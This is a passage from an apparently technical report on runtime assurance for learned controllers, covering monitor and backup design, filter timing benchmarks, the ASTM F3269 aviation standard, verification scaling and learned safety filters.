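where $a_{\max}$ is the maximum acceleration, $d$ the distance to the other spacecraft and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance allowed. They define $v$ as the velocity in the direction of the other spacecraft. If $v$ is positive during an approach, as that wording suggests, the formula is satisfied at any approach speed. It works only if $v$ is positive when the spacecraft is moving away, which is presumably what the software uses. But a programmer who followed the text would build a monitor that never prevents a collision.

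Independent review and formal verification can catch such errors, and software tools can prevent some of them. The programme's RTA software computes the constraints' derivatives automatically, because engineers often make mistakes when deriving them by hand.

### A backup that can finish the job

The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might activate it. Suppose a delivery drone's backup hovers until an operator takes over. If the monitor tracks only position and speed, it may hand control to the backup when the battery has 30 seconds of charge left. The drone will then hover as designed until the battery runs out, and fall.

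Designers can include battery charge in the state, so that a drone with too little charge to reach a landing site is no longer in the recoverable set. They can also provide several backups, such as returning home, landing at the nearest clear site and descending by parachute, with a rule for choosing among them.

### When other people can cause a collision

Krasowski and colleagues describe two weaker guarantees for settings where other agents can make a collision inevitable. *Legal safety* requires a car to avoid collisions as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. *Passive safety* requires a robot to come to rest before any collision.

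Passive safety still restricts the robot. If a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 m/s brakes at 1 m/s², it stops in 1.5 seconds after travelling 1.1 m. A worker who walks towards it at 2 m/s covers 3 m in that time, so the robot needs at least 4.1 m of clear space, or 8.6 m if the worker might run at 5 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumed top speed for people, and a person can still walk into the robot after it stops.

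Stopping is a reasonable response in a warehouse, but in the fast lane of a motorway it may cause a crash. Legal safety suits traffic better, but it does not cover a driver who runs a red light. An assurance argument that relies on legal safety should therefore estimate how often people break the rules they are assumed to follow.

### Finishing in time

An assurance argument must show that the backup takes effect in time. The car from earlier sections, 20 m from a wall at 13 m/s, has 3.1 m to spare beyond its braking distance and covers that margin in 0.24 seconds. If detecting the danger, switching to the backup and applying the brakes takes 0.3 seconds, the car hits the wall.

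Dunlap and colleagues timed several projection filters on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant processor, which can withstand some of the radiation in space. They estimate that the inspection task needs no more than ten decisions per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. The table gives times in milliseconds for the filters alone, with random proposals:

| Filter | Typical, radiation-tolerant | Longest, radiation-tolerant | Longest, commercial |
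|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.12 | 0.42 | 148 |
| Implicit, 2 simulated steps | 0.5 | 0.81 | 543 |
| Implicit, 20 simulated steps | 5.5 | 9.2 | 64 |
| Discrete-time | 4–15 | 60,000 | 579 |

The discrete-time filter checks the state at the next decision instead of the current rate of change. That makes its constraints nonlinear, so it needs a less predictable solver. The solver sometimes failed to finish within the researchers' 60-second time limit.

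Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every version except the discrete-time one can run ten times a second. But the longest times they report for two of those versions on commercial processors are too long for that rate, although one of these times, the 543, may be a labelling error, since the other figures in its row closely match the discrete-time filter's. Hobbs and colleagues later reported a maximum of 2 milliseconds from the same tests, which fits the fastest versions on the radiation-tolerant processor but not the results on the commercial ones. The commercial processors ran Python and the radiation-tolerant one ran C++, which may explain much of the difference. The study did not test radiation-hardened processors, the slower kind that long missions need.

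Averages are a poor guide to whether a filter meets its deadline. The typical times above leave out the slowest quarter of the tests, which included the 60-second runs. Even the longest observed time is not a proven maximum. If 10,000 independent tests contain no overrun, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which at ten decisions a second is about one overrun every five and a half minutes.

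The policy can also affect the timing. On the radiation-tolerant processor, the discrete-time filter never took more than 62 milliseconds with one trained policy, but it reached the 60-second limit with another. With a solver like this, engineers who replace the policy would have to repeat the timing tests, even if they don't have to repeat the safety proof.

A solver that always performs the same number of steps avoids unpredictable delays, though its answer may be less accurate. The system can also keep a safe action ready in case the calculation runs late, as the Black-Box Simplex architecture does with its stored plan.

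### The aviation standard F3269

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, F3269, whose current text is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards, and it wrote this one mainly for drones. A *complex function* is any software or hardware that engineers have not developed to the usual aviation standards, including a learned policy. Four trusted components surround it:

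| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and the backup use it |
| Safety monitor | Decides which controller should be in charge |
| RTA switch | Passes on the output of exactly one controller |
| Recovery function | Acts as the backup controller |

The input manager checks sensor readings against a valid range and against other sensors. The range check rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees. A compass stuck at 90 degrees would pass that check, but its reading would conflict with other sensors when the aircraft turned.

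The monitor uses two boundaries. When the system crosses the inner one, the monitor selects a backup. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and if the system crosses it, the RTA system has by definition failed, even if no accident occurs.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. ASTM defines the coverage of the RTA system as

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M},j}\Big),$$

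where $D_{\text{RF},i}$ contains the conditions in which backup $i$ is known to work, and $D_{\text{M},j}$ those in which monitor $j$ is known to detect danger. For example, if a drone's only backup works in winds up to 15 m/s and its only monitor works above a height of 10 m, the RTA system does not cover landing. Designers may use the system only within its coverage.

The formula can overstate coverage when there are several hazards. A drone might have a monitor that detects nearby aircraft and a backup that avoids only the ground. The formula could count their overlap as covered, although the backup doesn't avoid aircraft. Calculating coverage separately for each hazard would prevent this error.

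To address the failures described above, F3269 also requires designers to account for delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and detect failures in the RTA components. How rigorously they must develop each component depends on a safety assessment of the aircraft. F3269 mostly leaves numerical limits, such as the acceptable rate of false alarms, to each project. To comply, designers adapt its general requirements to their aircraft, include them in the aircraft's specification, and verify them.

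The architecture suits switchover best, since the switch passes on only one controller's output. A projection filter could perhaps count as a recovery function that receives the policy's proposal through the input manager. An action mask is harder to fit, because it acts before the policy chooses an action and the diagram has no component at that point. ASTM also advises designers not to use RTA to compensate for a badly designed complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues say that RTA does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

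### How regulators use the standard

The first edition of F3269 dates from 2017. ASTM approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and published it that November. ASTM lists it as active, and a 2026 contents list from the Japanese Standards Association still includes it.

Following the standard does not by itself get an aircraft approved. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can accept a *means of compliance*, a recognised way of showing that a design meets a rule. It announces some acceptances in public notices, such as *Accepted Means of Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2026), which concerns a company's method for drone flights over people. There appears to be no such notice for F3269, so each applicant would probably have to make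 the case for it to the FAA.

The FAA still treats runtime assurance partly as a research topic, listing it under supporting research in a briefing on its AI safety roadmap (FAA, 2024). An FAA-style approval might also reduce one of the standard's main benefits. ASTM says that its architecture lets designers upgrade the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. But according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the roadmap says that each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance. The two positions are compatible if regulators accept a short check when the layer around the policy has not changed.

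Researchers are also studying other kinds of evidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies *overarching properties* to a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. This approach builds a structured argument from stated premises.

### Why verification gets harder with size

The most precise way to find a recoverable set is to divide the state space into a grid and calculate, for each point, whether the machine can stay safe from there. With 100 values per state variable, the grid grows as follows:

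| State variables | Grid points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 1 trillion trillion |

Storing one four-byte number per point would take 4 terabytes for six variables, and a drone that moves in three dimensions has 12 variables. Yin and colleagues note that the growth remains exponential even with graphics processors, which only make each calculation faster.

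Set-based methods instead describe the whole region with a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, which takes only 90 numbers to specify in 12 dimensions. The method then has to show that every state in the ellipsoid has an action that leads back into it, which is much less work than checking a grid.

But a simple shape may fit badly. If the true recoverable set is a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.03% in 12. A better shape would reduce this loss. A zonotope, for example, can match the box exactly, but real recoverable sets are rarely so regular. To predict motion, the methods also replace the set of states the machine might reach with a larger set that is easier to calculate. Both simplifications make the monitor more conservative.

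### Learning a filter and verifying it afterwards

Two methods from 2026 use learning to avoid some of this work. Yin and colleagues start from a conventional projection filter, which plans several actions ahead and requires the plan $y$ to satisfy

$$Hy + b(x) \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the current state. Engineers normally derive $H$ and $b$ from a model. Here, PPO learns them by trial and error, with penalties for violations and for unnecessary corrections. The trained filter then runs ten steps of a standard solver at each decision, which takes 36 to 120 times fewer arithmetic operations than the conventional filter.

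Because the filter is still an optimisation problem, engineers can try to verify it after training. Suppose the proposed safe set contains all states with $Gx \le c$, and the machine follows the linear model $x' = Ax + Bu$. The filter keeps the machine in that set if

$$\max_{x,\,a}\ \max_i\ \Big(G_i\big(Ax + B\,u(x,a)\big) - c_i\Big) \le 0,$$

where $u(x,a)$ is the filter's output for proposal $a$, and $x$ ranges over the whole set. In other words, even the worst combination of state and proposal leads back into the set. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so Yin and colleagues suggest calculating an upper limit on it. If the limit is zero or less, the filter passes. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

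A filter that passed would have the same kind of guarantee as a hand-designed one, covering every step and every policy. But the proof needs $A$ and $B$, so only the training is model-free. The proof also assumes that the solver runs until it finds the best solution, but much of the filter's speed comes from stopping the solver after ten iterations.

The learned constraints may also have no solution for some states. The test considers only states with a valid solution, so it would miss these states however long the solver ran. Engineers would have to check separately that a solution always exists. If the safe set is bounded, they need to check only its corners, because the states with a solution form a convex set.

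Yin and colleagues tested their trained filters on three simulated systems and report no certificate for any of the filters. The learned filter had no violations in 100 episodes per test, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% of episodes. The conventional filter sometimes stopped working because it could not find a safe plan, even on a simple linear system, where a correctly built filter with an exact model should always have a plan after a safe start. The comparison may therefore reflect a fault in that particular filter. Yin and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real machines for future work.

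### Building a filter on a learned model

Eisele and colleagues also learn the filter, but they train it only in simulations run on a model learned from data. The model consists of several neural networks that each predict the next state, and the method treats it as unreliable where their predictions disagree strongly. During training, entering an unreliable region counts as a failure, just like a crash. The policy then runs with the filter in place and collects new data, which improves the model and allows the next filter to be less restrictive.

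The aim is for the machine to stay safe with high probability for a limited time:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } T \text{ steps}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

This is weaker than a hard guarantee, and the method does not prove that a trained filter achieves it. The simulated results carry over to the real machine only if the model is accurate wherever the networks agree, but networks trained on similar data can agree on a wrong answer.

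Eisele and colleagues do prove a lower limit on the expected time to failure. If $q$ is the filter's value estimate, scaled so that −1 means immediate failure and 1 means no failure ever, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{steps to failure}] \ge \frac{\ln\big((1-q)/2\big)}{\ln \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $q = 0.9$, the limit is about 298 steps, or half a minute at ten steps per second. The limit applies to the filter's true value, which the trained network only estimates. It is also an average, so some runs could fail much sooner.

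In simulation, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the alternatives, a reduction that would be useful for a laboratory robot that can survive an occasional fall. On a version of the cart-and-pole task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. It also worked on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, far too many for a grid, but the reliable region grew slowly and performance stopped improving. The method needs some initial data, so engineers must first find another safe way to operate the machine.
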